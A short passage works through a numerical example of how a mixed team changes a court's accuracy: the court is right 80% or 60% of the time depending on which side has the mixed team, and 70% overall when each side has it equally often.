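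The two measures could easily lead to different conclusions. Suppose that the truthful side wins 70% of trials between uniform teams, and that using a mixed team raises either side's chance of winning by 10 percentage points. The court is then right 80% of the time when the truthful side has the mixed team and 60% of the time when the other side has it. If each side has it equally often, the court is still right 70% of the time overall.
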